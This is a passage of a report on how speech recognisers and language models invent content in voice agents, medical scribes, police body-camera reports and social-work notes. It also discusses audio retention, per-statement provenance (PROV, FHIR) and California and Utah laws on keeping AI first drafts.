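*Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (2026) tests whether voice assistants stay silent when they hear words that sound like a command but are not meant for them, as when people talk to themselves. *Evaluating Real-Time Voice Agents* (2026), a survey, points out that a silent agent may still run a task in the background, so a tester also needs to check the agent's actions.

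Language-model repair does little to protect against fabrication, because an invented sentence may already be fluent. Repair can even create a command. When the surgical agent receives an empty transcript, Gemma replaces it with an instruction to select the tool used last. This is harmless in the operating theatre because it only keeps the current display, but a similar rule in an agent that places orders could repeat the last order.

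A database lookup will usually catch an invented name or account number, as it did with pat.doe@example.com, but it can't catch an invented instruction once the agent has opened the right account. Most stock fabrications contain no instruction, so probably only a small share would lead to a wrong action. The main exception is an invented "yes" just after the agent has asked a question. To measure this risk, a developer could have an agent offer a refund, play it ten seconds of office noise and count how often it issues the refund.

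### Screens and scanned documents

An agent that reads a screenshot or a scanned invoice depends on its image reader in the same way. Suppose a coffee stain hides one digit of an invoice for £1,840. The image reader should mark the digit as illegible, but if it is a language model, it may fill the gap with a likely digit, much as Whisper fills a silence with a likely phrase. If the image reader writes £1,240, the payment tool will accept the amount.

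The speech experiments can't show how often image readers do this. Their finding about wrong values probably applies to images too, since a payment with a wrong amount is still a valid tool call.

One practical advantage of images over a live phone call is that the agent can look again. It can enlarge the doubtful area or show it to the user beside the proposed amount. For a web page, it can often get the text from the page's code instead of the image. A second look by the same model is weaker protection, because the model may repeat its mistake.

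### Reading a value back before acting

An agent can prevent many wrong actions by reading the important details back to the user before it acts. Asking "Did you say fifty, five-zero, boxes?" would probably have helped the clinic manager, but asking "Shall I place the order?" would not have.

*τ-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tested how well voice agents collect exact names, addresses, identifiers, dates and times. A text agent completed all 200 tasks, but four voice systems did so reliably in only 14% to 41% of them. The researchers then instructed the agents to ask for spellings, read values back, accept corrections and get confirmation. This raised the success rate by 14 to 31 percentage points and added 21 to 28 seconds to each call.

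When the agents checked a wrong value with the caller, they fixed only 24% to 37% of the errors. For a check to work, the caller has to notice the mistake, and the agent then has to hear the correction over the same poor line.

The agent may also misspeak when it reads the value back. *EVA-Bench*, a 2026 framework for testing voice agents, checks the agent's speech for wrong amounts, dates and codes, letter by letter where necessary. If the agent says "fifteen" but its tool call contains 50, the caller will confirm the wrong order. The agent should therefore read the value out directly from the tool call it is about to send, and a developer should test that the voice pronounces it correctly.

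Asking a speaker to repeat something can introduce new errors, because people don't always repeat themselves exactly. In an example from *Ask, Don't Guess* (2026), a recogniser correctly transcribed the ungrammatical phrase "There something like that". The system asked for the words again, received "There's something like that", and replaced the original transcript with the wrong one, though the change was harmless.

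Frequent checks also annoy users. *When Should Users Check?* (2025), a study of agents that carry out tasks with many steps, found that people accepted fewer checks when the agent was accurate. The researchers weigh the time spent on checks against the cost of finding and fixing a mistake later. In a simple version of this trade-off, a check is worthwhile if:

p × r × L > c

Here p is the chance that the value is wrong, r is the chance that the check corrects it, L is the harm from the mistake and c is the burden of the check. Suppose an agent mishears 5% of values and a 25-second check corrects half of these errors. Checking then prevents one mistake in every 40 calls and takes about 17 minutes over those calls. Preventing a mistake in a large bank transfer is worth that much time, but preventing one in a song request is not.

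Reading a request back to the caller also protects against fabricated requests, as long as the caller is listening. Someone who has asked for nothing will probably object on hearing that the agent is about to cancel an order. But the protection fails if the recogniser then outputs a "yes" that the caller never said, since "yes" is the answer the retail rules in *τ-Voice* require before any change to the database.

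For high-stakes actions, a developer could have the agent ask for an answer that a recogniser is unlikely to produce from noise, such as the last three digits of the order number. A key press on the phone would be safer still, because it doesn't depend on speech recognition.

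## Nabla's erased recordings and ways to mark where a statement came from

Nabla makes a medical scribe based on Whisper. In October 2024, its chief technology officer, Martin Raison, told the Associated Press that the scribe erased the original audio for "data safety reasons". Without the audio, nobody could compare a transcript with what the patient had said. Burke and Schellmann (2024) reported in *Researchers say an AI-powered transcription tool used in hospitals invents things* that over 30,000 clinicians and 40 health systems had started using the product. Nabla estimated that the scribe had transcribed 7 million visits.

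William Saunders, a research engineer who had left OpenAI that February, objected that "you can't catch errors if you take away the ground truth." He worried about cases where nobody double-checks the transcript or clinicians can't go back to the recording. The reporters did not identify any patient harmed by a Nabla note, but they pointed out that consultations are confidential, which makes such harm hard to find.

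### Nabla's reasons and evidence

*All you need to know about Nabla's privacy and security features* (Baudelaire, 2023) explains that Nabla's software processed audio in small chunks and discarded each one, so it never held a full recording. By default, Nabla deleted transcripts and notes after 14 days and its backups a week later. After three weeks, a hospital would normally have only the note in the patient's record.

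Two days after the investigation appeared, Nabla (2024) replied that storing every recording by default "would raise more ethics and privacy problems than it would solve". Clinicians could choose to store the audio of a particular visit if their employer allowed it and the patient consented.

The company also described its safeguards. It had retrained Whisper on 7,000 hours of medical audio. A language model split each note into individual facts and checked them against the transcript and other information about the patient. The clinician reviewed the note soon after the visit, while they still remembered it. Nabla had by then processed 9 million encounters, and it said users had never reported hallucination as a significant issue.

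The lack of complaints is weak evidence, because doctors can't report invented sentences they overlook. Without the audio, nobody can later count how many they overlooked.

Nabla also ran its recogniser on the 187 recordings for which Whisper had fabricated text in Koenecke and colleagues' study. Nabla (2024) reported that human reviewers checked the results three times and found no fabrications. This is a good result, but by December 2023 Whisper itself transcribed most of these recordings without fabricating anything. As in the comparison with rival services, the recordings were chosen because Whisper failed on them, so they can't show where a different recogniser fails. That would require checking a random sample of Nabla's own consultations against the audio.

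### What vendors keep now

Nabla says more than 85,000 clinicians now use its products, for over 20 million encounters a year. According to its security page, the company still stores no audio by default and keeps notes for 14 days, a period customers can change.

Other products also keep no recording. Bishops Road Medical Centre, an NHS practice in Wales, tells patients in *Use of Ambient Scribe Technology* that its scribe, Heidi, saves no audio. Heidi's customers can keep transcripts for between 1 and 90 days, according to Heidi Health's *What is Data Storage in Healthcare?* Outside medicine, ChatGPT's record mode deletes audio immediately after transcription and keeps the transcript for as long as the customer's settings allow, according to OpenAI's *Enterprise compliance information for ChatGPT record mode*.

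Abridge, a competitor of Nabla, keeps the audio for a limited time, which varies by customer, and lets clinicians play it. Kaiser Permanente told reporters that it stores Abridge recordings for no more than 14 days, according to LAist's *Your medical provider might be recording your mental health care visits*. UC Davis Health tells patients the period is 30 days in its *Clinical Note-Taking Technology*. Athelas' scribe keeps audio and transcripts indefinitely unless the medical practice sets a limit (Athelas' *Scribe retention policy* recommends starting with a long one).

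Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot experience for nurses FAQs* gives a retention period of up to 90 days for audio, though nurses cannot play it back. The same page also states that the software does not retain audio after processing. The 90-day figure is probably correct, because Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions about Dragon Copilot* gives it too.

| Product | How long audio lasts | What a clinician can check a note against |
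|---|---|---|
| Nabla, by default | Not stored | Transcript, for 14 days |
| Heidi, at the Welsh practice | Not stored | Transcript, for 1 to 90 days |
| Abridge, at Kaiser Permanente | Up to 14 days | Transcript and audio |
| Abridge, at UC Davis Health | 30 days | Transcript and audio |
| Dragon Copilot for nurses | Up to 90 days | Transcript, until the end of the shift |

If Microsoft does keep the audio for 90 days, patients bear the privacy risk of a stored recording, but the nurse cannot use it to check an entry. Microsoft may use the data to improve the product, and selected employees can open recordings to resolve support problems.

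NHS England's *Guidance for IG professionals*, written for staff who manage patient information, allows an organisation to delete the recording and transcript once a professional has signed off the summary, unless the organisation needs them to monitor the tool's safety and accuracy. If a patient asks for copies of their data, the organisation should pause any deletion, so a patient who asks early enough can preserve the recording. A patient who discovers an invented allergy six months later can still ask for a correction, but will probably have no recording to support the request.

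### What a log can prove

A well-kept log can show which version of a recogniser ran, what text it produced, what the language model wrote from that text and who signed the result. If the transcript reads "fifteen" and the tool call contains 50, the log shows that the fault arose after transcription.

A log can't show that the patient or caller said the words. Let A be the audio and T the transcript. For a checker who sees only the transcript:

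P(verdict | T, A) = P(verdict | T)

The left side is the chance of a particular verdict, such as "invented", given the transcript and the audio, and the right side is the chance given the transcript alone. They are equal because the audio can influence this checker only through the transcript. If two recordings produce the same transcript, the checker is equally likely to reject it in either case.

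Suppose an agent asks 1,000 callers whether to cancel an order, and every transcript reads "Yes." In 990 calls the caller said it, and in the other ten the speech recogniser fabricated it. If the transcripts are otherwise identical, a checker who accepts them all misses the ten fabrications, while rejecting them all catches the ten but also blocks 990 real requests. Rejecting half at random would catch about five fabrications and block about 495 real requests. Someone who listened to the recordings could pick out the ten.

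Some invented text is easy to catch without audio, because people hardly ever say it. How suspicious a checker should be of a line depends on a ratio:

odds that a line is invented = times the recogniser invents it / times people say it

With made-up numbers for 10,000 consultations:

| Line in the transcript | Invented | Really spoken | Odds that it is invented |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Thanks for watching." | 20 | 1 | 20 to 1 |
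| "I'm allergic to penicillin." | 1 | 500 | 1 to 500 |

A checker should delete the first line and accept the second, but will then miss the one patient in 10,000 who has a false allergy on record. A better-informed checker can estimate these odds more accurately, for example by learning which phrases a recogniser tends to invent. But no checker, however intelligent, can tell the one invented penicillin allergy from the 500 real ones if the transcripts look alike. This is true for both a hospital auditor and an AI monitor that reads another agent's logs.

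The limit doesn't apply if the checker has other evidence about the conversation. A doctor who was in the room remembers some of it, which strongly supports Nabla's point about prompt review. A medical history also helps if it records that the patient has taken penicillin safely. An auditor a year later has no memory of the visit. Nabla told the Associated Press that its rule requiring clinicians to approve notes could change, and without that review, doctors would no longer check the notes against their memory.

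Automatic checks usually compare a note with the transcript. Abridge's *The Science of Confabulation Elimination* describes a model that looks for unsupported claims in draft notes. On the company's own benchmark, it caught 97% of these claims, compared with 82% for GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. In one example, a patient says Prozac, then corrects it to Lexapro, and the software fixes a draft that lists Prozac.

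This tests only the writing stage; the company evaluates its recogniser separately. If the recogniser invents "I'm allergic to aspirin," the check will rate an aspirin allergy in the note as "directly supported", its highest grade. The 97% is also hard to interpret without a false-alarm rate, since a program that flagged every sentence would catch 100%.

### Copies of one transcript

An invented allergy can soon appear in several places. The language model puts it in the note, a program copies it to the allergy list, the doctor mentions it in a referral letter and the pharmacy's software adds a warning. An investigator would find the allergy in the transcript and four other records, but all five depend on one transcription.

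Agreement between sources is informative only when they could have been wrong separately. Suppose a nurse and a doctor each record a patient's allergies, and each makes a mistake 5% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, both will be wrong about 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25% of the time, and they will rarely record the same wrong drug. If the doctor copies the nurse's entry, both will be wrong 5% of the time and will always agree.

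Before deleting the audio, a developer can run a different recogniser on it and store any disagreements alongside the transcript. The second recogniser is only a partly independent source, because the two may make some of the same errors, such as transcribing silence as "thank you". Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between a recogniser and a person who listened to the audio.

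### Marking individual statements

Provenance is a record of where a statement came from, what processed it and who checked it. Many AI scribes offer at most a label for the whole document. NHS England's *Using AI-enabled ambient scribing products in health and care settings* suggests ending a letter with a line saying that a scribe helped write it and a professional has reviewed it. Marks on individual statements can help a reader decide which sentences to doubt, which a line about the whole letter doesn't do.

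Each sentence in the note can carry a **link to the audio** that supports it. Abridge's *Verify a Note With Linked Evidence* describes this feature in a commercial product. The clinician highlights text in the note, the software highlights the matching passage of the transcript, and double-clicking that passage plays the original audio. Playing the audio is the most important step, because the transcript is only the recogniser's output.

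A developer can pass on the recogniser's confidence score with each word. A plain transcript shows "aspirin" the same way whether the recogniser gave the word a probability of 99% or 35%. Each word should keep its own score, because an average over the sentence can hide a weak guess, as it does in Whisper's own filter.

Later stages should lower the score, never raise it, unless they have new evidence. If the recogniser is right about "aspirin" with a probability of 0.35 and the language model copies such facts correctly 98% of the time, the chance that both steps went well is:

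0.35 × 0.98 ≈ 0.34

The multiplication assumes that the second figure holds whether or not the first step succeeded.

A blank allergy field could mean that the patient has no allergies, that nobody asked or that the answer was inaudible. Software should store these as different values. A recogniser could mark a passage as inaudible when voice activity detection finds a voice but no word gets a high probability, and write nothing when there is no voice. The language model needs an instruction to keep the word "inaudible" instead of filling in a likely answer.

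A note can mix what someone said with what the software inferred. In Abridge's example, the patient and clinician discuss metformin and a blood-sugar test, and the note mentions diabetes, although neither of them used the word. Abridge calls this a reasonable inference and has a separate grade for questionable ones. In the essay *AI hallucinations in medicine are more than made-up facts*, the physician Bahamonde (2026) likewise separates what a clinician observed, inferred and verified, and stresses that "unverified" does not mean "false".

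The label "heard" is slightly misleading for a speech recogniser's output, because the recogniser can output words that nobody spoke. "In transcript" would be more accurate. The label "checked" should include who did the check and what they used, since a doctor replaying the clip is very different from a doctor relying on memory or a language model reading the transcript.

### The PROV and FHIR standards

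Hospitals exchange records between many programs, so these marks need a common format. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which develops web standards, published *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013), a general model of provenance that defines three basic types.

| PROV type | Definition, shortened | In a medical scribe |
|---|---|---|
| Entity | A physical, digital or conceptual thing with some fixed aspects | Recording, transcript, note |
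| Activity | Something that occurs over time and acts on or with entities | Transcription, drafting, sign-off |
| Agent | Something with some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity | Recogniser, clinician, hospital |

Named relations connect these types. For one transcription, a program might write:

used(transcription, recording)
wasGeneratedBy(transcript, transcription)
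wasDerivedFrom(transcript, recording)

The first two lines describe transcription taking in the recording and producing the transcript. The third is a stronger statement, because derivation means the recording influenced the transcript. Moreau and Missier give the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint in making the picture, but the picture does not derive from it.

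An invented sentence is in a similar position. The recogniser took in the audio while producing the sentence, but no words in the audio led to it. PROV leaves it to whoever writes the record to decide when a derivation holds. If a scribe automatically adds the third line for every sentence, it will record a derivation for fabrications too. A careful developer would record the first two lines automatically and add the third only after some check on that sentence. PROV also allows provenance for the provenance itself, so the record can include who or what made that check.

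FHIR, a standard for exchanging health data from the organisation HL7, adapts this model. In FHIR, a resource is a unit of data such as a patient's details or an allergy entry. A Provenance resource is a separate record about one or more of them. HL7's *Resource Provenance*, from a draft of FHIR's sixth release, includes these fields:

| Field | Content | Required? |
|---|---|---|
| Target | The resource that the activity created or changed | Yes |
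| Agent | The person, organisation or device involved | Yes |
| Activity | What happened | No |
| Entity | The material used, such as a source document | No |
| Signature | A digital signature on the target | No |

Each record covers one activity, so transcription, drafting and sign-off need separate records. HL7 has mapped every part of the resource to W3C PROV, so a program can convert the records into that format.

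Two of the rules limit what such a record can prove. Because the entity field is optional, a scribe can produce a valid record that names no source. References to sources also "need not be resolvable", so a link may identify a recording without giving access to it. A scribe that has erased its audio can therefore supply a complete provenance record linking to a recording that no longer exists. A digital signature can show that nobody has changed the note since the doctor signed it, but not whether the note contained fabrications.

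### The aspirin allergy in a provenance record

In the three-scribe audit, one product recorded a definite aspirin allergy for a patient with chest pain whose answer about allergies was inaudible. The table uses made-up times and probabilities to show how a better-designed scribe might handle the same few seconds.

| Step | Output | Provenance |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Audio file | Device, date, consultation |
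| Transcription | "[inaudible]" | Link to 4:12–4:15 of the audio; recogniser and version; voice present; best guess "aspirin", 35% |
| Drafting | "Allergies: asked, answer inaudible" | Link to the transcript line; language model and version |
| Sign-off | Signed note | Clinician, time, whether they played the clip |
| Update of allergy list | "Allergies not established, ask patient" | Link to the signed note |

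FHIR could hold most of this, but a developer would have to add extensions for confidence and for a time span within a recording, because FHIR has no dedicated provenance field for either. IHE's *Mobile Cross-Enterprise Document Data Element Extraction (mXDE)* (2024), a specification for extracting individual facts from medical documents, already provides a pattern for the last row. It requires a provenance record that labels the fact as a derivation.

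The scribe might still make the mistake and put "Aspirin allergy" in the signed note. If the transcript line is "[inaudible]", the language model added the allergy. If the line is "I'm allergic to aspirin" with a score of 35%, the allergy came from the recogniser's guess, and a later stage did not take the score into account. An investigator could quickly tell from this record which had happened, and the vendor would know which component to fix.

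The record also helps before anyone investigates. A doctor who sees "aspirin allergy, unchecked, 35%" has a reason to ask the patient again before withholding the drug. A program that screens prescriptions could likewise request confirmation instead of blocking the order.

The hardest case is when a recogniser invents the sentence and gives it a score of 95%. The transcript, note and allergy list would then agree, the links would all work and no score would look suspicious. Only someone who played the three seconds of audio or asked the patient would discover the error.

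### How the marks can mislead

A program chooses the links, and it can choose badly. For "aspirin allergy", it might link to the doctor's question about allergies, or to a later remark that aspirin would help. Either passage looks relevant at a glance, so the clinician has to read or play it to check whether it supports the sentence. When they play it, seeing "aspirin" on the screen may make a muffled sound seem clearer than it is, so it would be safer to hide the text until they have typed what they heard.

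Links to the audio don't help doctors find omissions, and they take time to use. The notes in Asgari and colleagues' study averaged about 29 sentences, so playing ten seconds of audio for each would take nearly five minutes. Few doctors will do that for every patient. They could check only allergies, drugs and doses, or a scribe could select low-confidence passages for them to check.

That selection works only if the scores are well calibrated, meaning that about 90% of the words with a score of 90% are correct. Whisper's scores are a poor guide to fabrications, as Jasiński and colleagues showed with their detector. A misleading score may be worse than none if it leads a doctor to skip a passage. Developers can test calibration by grouping words by score and comparing each group with human transcripts, but the test recordings need to include silence and noise.

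Marks can also disappear when text is edited or moved between programs. In Dragon Copilot, a blue background shows which sections of a note the AI wrote, but it vanishes when the clinician makes an edit, according to Microsoft's *The review workflow*. A doctor who corrects one word may remove the warning from a whole section. In the nursing version, values lose the links to their sources once the nurse files them in the patient's record.

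After that, the values "behave like any other flowsheet value", according to Microsoft's *Dragon Copilot FAQs (nurse managers)* (2025). A manager can't open the transcript, which only the nurse who made the recording can see. The hospital's record system may still show that a value came from Dragon Copilot, which would help an auditor find such values but not verify them.

FHIR provenance has a similar weakness. The provenance record points to the allergy entry, but the entry does not have to point back. If a hospital sends the entry to a clinic without the provenance record, the clinic receives what looks like an ordinary allergy entry. A mark that must survive copying should be part of the entry itself, as with "asked, answer inaudible".

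Some lawyers would keep most of this information out of the medical record. In Epstein Becker Green's *Jim Flynn and Alaap Shah Quoted in Healthcare IT News*, Shah argues that the record should be "a clean statement of clinical reasoning and evidence" and would store system logs and confidence scores in a separate repository. This would spare doctors clutter, and an auditor could still trace a statement if the note contained an identifier for the matching log. But the note still needs to say that the answer was inaudible, because that is clinical information the next doctor needs.

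### Privacy and how much audio to keep

Stored recordings carry risks, particularly in mental health care. In LAist's article, policy analyst Nicole Alvarez warns that others could use a record of someone's lowest moments against them in disputes over jobs, child custody or immigration. Ilana Marcucci-Morris, a social worker at Kaiser Permanente, believes that recording a therapy session changes how the patient behaves. If patients hold back, the conversation is less useful, even if the recording is accurate. Burke and Schellmann also spoke to Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, a California lawmaker who refused to let a health network share audio of her child's appointment with technology companies.

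Deleting the audio but keeping the transcript removes only part of the privacy risk. The transcript contains the same disclosures and is easier to search and copy, though it lacks the person's voice. Deleting the audio also destroys the best evidence of transcription errors. Nabla's policy is more consistent, because it deletes its transcripts as well.

A vendor doesn't need to store every visit to measure how often its product fabricates. If Nabla asked for consent at randomly chosen visits until it had 1,000 recordings, it could compare them with the notes and then delete them. That is 0.005% of its 20 million annual encounters. If 1% of the visits had an invented statement in the note, the margin of error would be about:

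1.96 × √(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000) ≈ 0.6 percentage points

At 20 minutes a visit, the listening alone would take one person about nine weeks. The audit's estimate could be wrong if patients who agree to a recording differ from those who refuse. Nabla already lets clinicians store a visit, but those visits aren't a random sample. NHS England's exception for safety monitoring would allow such an audit.

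A sample gives an error rate but can't settle a dispute about one patient's aspirin allergy. To help settle such disputes, a scribe could keep the few seconds of audio behind each allergy, drug and dose for longer than the rest of the consultation. Most of what the patient confided would still be deleted on schedule. The clips would reveal an invented allergy, but not a real one that the scribe left out, because the scribe would have saved no clip of it.

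## A film soundtrack in a police report, and laws on keeping the first draft

In late 2025, the police department of Heber City, Utah, tried out two programs that write draft reports from body-camera recordings. According to one draft, an officer had turned into a frog. Sergeant Keel of the department explained in FOX 13 News' *Ribbit ribbit!* that the camera had picked up "The Princess and the Frog", a Disney film playing in the background.

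### Two versions of the story

The Park Record's *Heber City Police Department test-pilots AI software* (2025), a local newspaper report, places the frog story in a different city. Police chief Parker Sever told the Heber City council in late October that he had heard the story from his son-in-law, an officer in West Jordan, Utah. In his version, the film was "Harry Potter", and the draft went on to describe a magic book that granted wishes. Heber City's trial began later, in early November.

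The story probably moved from West Jordan to Heber City as people retold it. There could have been two separate incidents, but two this similar within a few weeks would be quite a coincidence. Sever told the story before his department's trial began, so the incident may not have happened in Heber City at all. He may also have had the film wrong, since the plot fits "The Princess and the Frog" better.

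Later reports disagree about the program and the setting too. FOX 13 and the OECD's *AI Police Report Error Claims Officer Turned Into Frog in Utah* (2026) both name Draft One, a product of the police-technology company Axon. Axios' *How AI turned a Utah police officer into a frog* (2026) dates the draft to December and reports that the film was playing at the scene. MotorBiscuit places the error at a traffic stop that police staged for reporters, but FOX 13 describes that stop as a demonstration of the other program, Code Four. A copy of the draft might resolve these disagreements, but Draft One did not keep its original drafts at the time.

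### How film dialogue becomes an event

The film was on the recording, so the frog was not strictly a fabrication. The software misidentified the source of the words. Medical scribes make a similar mistake when they attribute a husband's asthma to his wife, although the husband, unlike the film's characters, is present.

Suppose police answer a call about a couple's argument, and a television is on nearby.

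| Stage | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Sound in the home | An actor shouts "I'll kill you" over tense music |
| Transcript | "I'll kill you." |
| Draft report | "The husband threatened to kill his wife." |

Someone who played the recording would hear the music and probably recognise a film. The transcript contains only the words, and the language model attributes them to the most likely person in the story. Even if the transcript had a word error rate of zero, the report would attribute to the husband a threat he never made.

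Voice activity detection would not help, because a film soundtrack contains speech. Software that separates speakers might label the actor "Speaker 3" without indicating that the voice came from a television.

Removing all background voices would also remove useful evidence. An Associated Press report in Fortune (2024) describes a draft written from all the sounds and radio chatter that an Oklahoma City sergeant's camera picked up. The draft included the colour of the suspects' car, which another officer had mentioned but the sergeant did not remember hearing. A safer approach would be to quote such words in the draft and mark the speaker as unknown.

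Heber City's body cameras have since begun translating conversations aloud during traffic stops, according to KPCW's *Heber City police using AI for live translation, report writing* (2026), so the recordings now include the camera's voice. If a report-writing program attributes the camera's English translation to a Spanish-speaking driver, a translation error could appear in the report as the driver's own statement.

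### Why a believable line is more dangerous

An officer who reads about a frog knows without playing the recording that the draft is wrong. A film line such as "I'll kill you" would be harder to catch, because people do say that in arguments. An officer who was talking to someone else at the time may assume that the camera caught a remark they missed. The Oklahoma City sergeant was pleased with the car's colour because it seemed to come from such a remark.

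Prosecutors typically rely on what the police give them, so the invented threat could lead to a charge against the husband. It could also affect the officer's testimony. Casper defence lawyer Keith Nachbar says in Cowboy State Daily's *Wyoming Police Departments Testing AI To Generate Reports, Look At Evidence* (2026) that officers use their reports to remember an incident months or years later. David Ferguson, director of the Utah Association of Criminal Defense Lawyers, told the Park Record that people tend to absorb another person's observations when they compare notes, and that a draft could affect an officer in the same way.

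The officer might then sincerely testify to hearing the threat. A jury would see that the report and the testimony agree, although both depend on one line from a film.

### Draft One and its safeguards

Draft One transcribes the camera's audio and uses a language model to turn the transcript into a narrative. It does not use the video, whereas Code Four uses both audio and video. Video might help a program detect a television, but only if the television is in view.

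In a demonstration for Voice Media Group, an officer in Arvada, Colorado, took a mock report of a stolen vehicle in a conversation that lasted seven and a half minutes. The draft report was ready about five minutes after the officer docked the camera. Drafts contain prompts for details such as a suspect's appearance, and the officer must edit or delete each prompt before continuing. The officer then approves the text and pastes it into the department's database.

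Departments can also have Draft One insert obvious errors that the officer must correct. The sheriff's office in Summit County, Utah, used this setting in a 90-day trial with six deputies. It did not let them use the program for major incidents or possible felonies. Sergeant Skyler Talbot considered the planted errors necessary, but they reduced the time savings so much that the office did not buy the product. Heber City had the setting off, and Sever did not know that it existed.

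Planted errors encourage officers to read the draft, but officers can spot an obvious error, like the frog, without checking the recording. A deputy could correct every planted error and still leave in the threat that came from the film.

By default, the report ends with a statement that the officer has reviewed it and believes it matches their "recollection of the reported events", but a department can change this statement or turn it off. Draft One logs who used it, when and with what evidence. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, accuses Axon of designing the product "to defy transparency".

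### Arguments over time and trust

Police who like these programs mainly value the time they save. Keel reported saving six to eight hours a week, and by May 2026 Sever was saying that a report that used to take an hour took about ten minutes. Sever also considered the AI's reports better than the ones his officers used to write, partly because busy officers leave out details.

Axon claims that Draft One halves writing time, according to Daily Press' *Police departments weigh using AI to write drafts of officers' reports* (2026). But Techdirt's *Anchorage Police Department* (2025) reports that police in Anchorage, Alaska, found no time saving in a three-month trial and stopped using the tool. How carefully officers check the draft probably explains some of the difference. Ferguson worries less about an officer who cuts an hour's work to ten minutes than about one who cuts it to 30 seconds.

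Sever expects supervisors and records staff to catch faulty reports. They would notice a frog in a report, but a supervisor who reads the report without playing the recording cannot tell that a threat came from the film. Ferguson thinks defence lawyers will have to watch more footage to verify basic details. Some of the time that police save would then be offset by extra work for public defenders.

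Ferguson also worries that the software will misunderstand accents and slang. Axon says its studies found no statistically significant racial differences in the completeness, consistency or wording of drafts. It promised a fuller account in April 2024, but the Park Record could not find one.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) argued in 2024 that police departments should not let language models help write reports. The prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, refuses any narrative written with AI for now, though it hopes to rely on them in the near future.

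In the ACLU article *Another Problem With AI-Assisted Police Reports*, Stanley (2026) also raises a conflict of interest. A company that sells police other equipment may want reports to omit that equipment or show it favorably. Stanley describes this incentive but gives no evidence that any vendor has acted on it.

### What California and Utah require

California's Senate Bill 524 allows AI drafts but requires police to document them. The California Public Defenders Association sponsored the bill, and Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025. It added section 13663 to the California Penal Code. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a shorter law, had taken effect that May, so it covered Heber City's trial.

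| Duty | Utah | California |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | State that the report contains AI-generated content | State that AI wrote all or part of the report, and name every program used |
| Signature | Author certifies that they have read and reviewed the report for accuracy | Officer verifies that they have reviewed the report and that its facts are true and correct |
| First draft | None | Keep it as long as the official report |
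| Audit trail | None | Record who used the AI and what footage it drew on, for as long as the official report exists |

California defines the first draft as the initial document or narrative "produced solely by artificial intelligence". The draft does not count as the officer's statement, so a defence lawyer could not treat the frog as the officer's claim.

An earlier version of the California bill would have required departments to keep every draft and every change an officer made. Under the final law, if an officer generates a second, more detailed draft, the department need not keep it. A line from a film that first appeared in the second draft would look like the officer's own addition.

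Utah's legislators considered a second bill in 2026. As introduced, the Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required police departments to publish which safeguards they used, including planted errors. Heber City residents could then have learned that their department was not using them. A later version focused on publishing each department's AI policy. FastDemocracy's *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) records that the Senate passed the bill 28–0, but the House killed it on 6 March by striking its enacting clause.

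Other states have mostly regulated different uses of AI. CNA's *Navigating the Artificial Intelligence Governance Landscape* (2026), a guide for police leaders, describes a Texas law that focuses on transparency and bans some uses, and a Colorado law on discrimination by high-risk systems. Wooten (2026) reports in *NY lawmakers consider new rules for police use of artificial intelligence* that in late November New York's legislators were still considering rules for the police.

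### What each duty would reveal

Suppose the officer overlooks the film's threat and signs the report. The husband's lawyer learns from the **disclosure** that a program may have written that sentence, but the same warning applies to every other sentence in the report. California also requires the disclosure to name the program, which would have helped settle the argument over Draft One and Code Four if the frog report had come from there.

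The signature shows who vouched for the threat, but not whether the officer heard it, played the recording or just found it plausible. California's wording is stricter than Draft One's default statement, which an officer can honestly sign if they believe the report matches their memory, even when the draft has altered that memory.

The first draft shows whether the threat was already in the report when the program finished writing it. If it was, the lawyer knows the officer did not add it and has a reason to question whether the threat was real. But the draft can't show whether the husband said the words, an actor said them, or the program made them up.

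The **audit trail** identifies the recording, and when the lawyer plays it and hears the music, the mistake is obvious. Playing the recording is the most important step, but section 13663 does not itself require the department to keep it. If another rule allows the department to delete the recording before the lawyer plays it, the audit trail will identify a file that no longer exists. The section also doesn't clearly cover the transcript, which would help show whether the recogniser or the language model made the mistake.

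The first draft matters more for the sentence about the frog, because the officer would have deleted it before signing and the official report would contain no trace of it. If departments kept first drafts, they could compare a sample with the final reports and count how often officers correct a wrong speaker or an impossible event, though this count would miss false lines that officers left in. Without first drafts, the public learns about corrected errors only when someone mentions them.

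First drafts can also help explain an omission. 404 Media reports on a disputed case in which Texas police used licence-plate cameras to search for a woman who had had an abortion. A sergeant's report on the case, written with Draft One, does not mention any concern from her family. If the first draft mentioned such concern, the sergeant must have removed it. If it didn't, either Draft One left it out or nobody expressed it within range of the body camera, and someone would have to check the recordings to find out which.

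## Whether the people who sign and the people described catch invented entries

Many social workers in England and Scotland now record their conversations, let an AI tool draft the case note, and then check and sign it. Professional Social Work's *Social workers at risk of legal action over AI inaccuracies* describes one draft that recorded suicidal thoughts the client had "at no point" mentioned. The social worker noticed the statement and removed it, and said that not checking it could have had implications "further on down the road."

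The case comes from *Scribe and prejudice?*, a February 2026 report by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies how AI affects society.

### Checks that took two minutes or an hour

The researchers carried out 39 interviews across 17 local authorities between spring and autumn 2025, mostly with social workers who had used the tools, but also with managers who buy and evaluate the software. They then coded the interviews by theme, as the law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI transcription in social work records* (2026) explains.

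Everyone agreed that the social worker was responsible for the final text. The tools require a worker to sign off a draft before it goes further, according to CASCAIDr (2026), which gives legal advice on social care. But few agreed on what checking a draft should involve. In CELCIS's webinar *What are the impacts of using AI transcription tools in social care?*, Oliver Bruff, a researcher at the Institute, said some workers went through each draft line by line and took so long that the tool saved them no time. Others, he said, spent two minutes looking for glaring errors and then pasted the text into the council's system.

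None of the interviewees thought they had missed invented text in their own work, but some had seen errors in their colleagues' records. People can't report errors they have overlooked, so we would expect these answers even if everyone missed errors at the same rate.

One interviewee described a child's file that contained wrong names and somebody's remarks about their cat. The remarks were probably real, so the error was including them rather than making them up. The entry about suicidal thoughts is harder to classify. The tool may have drawn an unsupported inference if the client had talked about feeling hopeless, but it fabricated the statement if the client had said nothing of the kind.

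The interviews show that these errors occur and that some reach official files, but not how often. Nobody compared a random sample of records with the recordings. Bruff said the frequency was hard to estimate because councils' evaluations mostly measure time saved.

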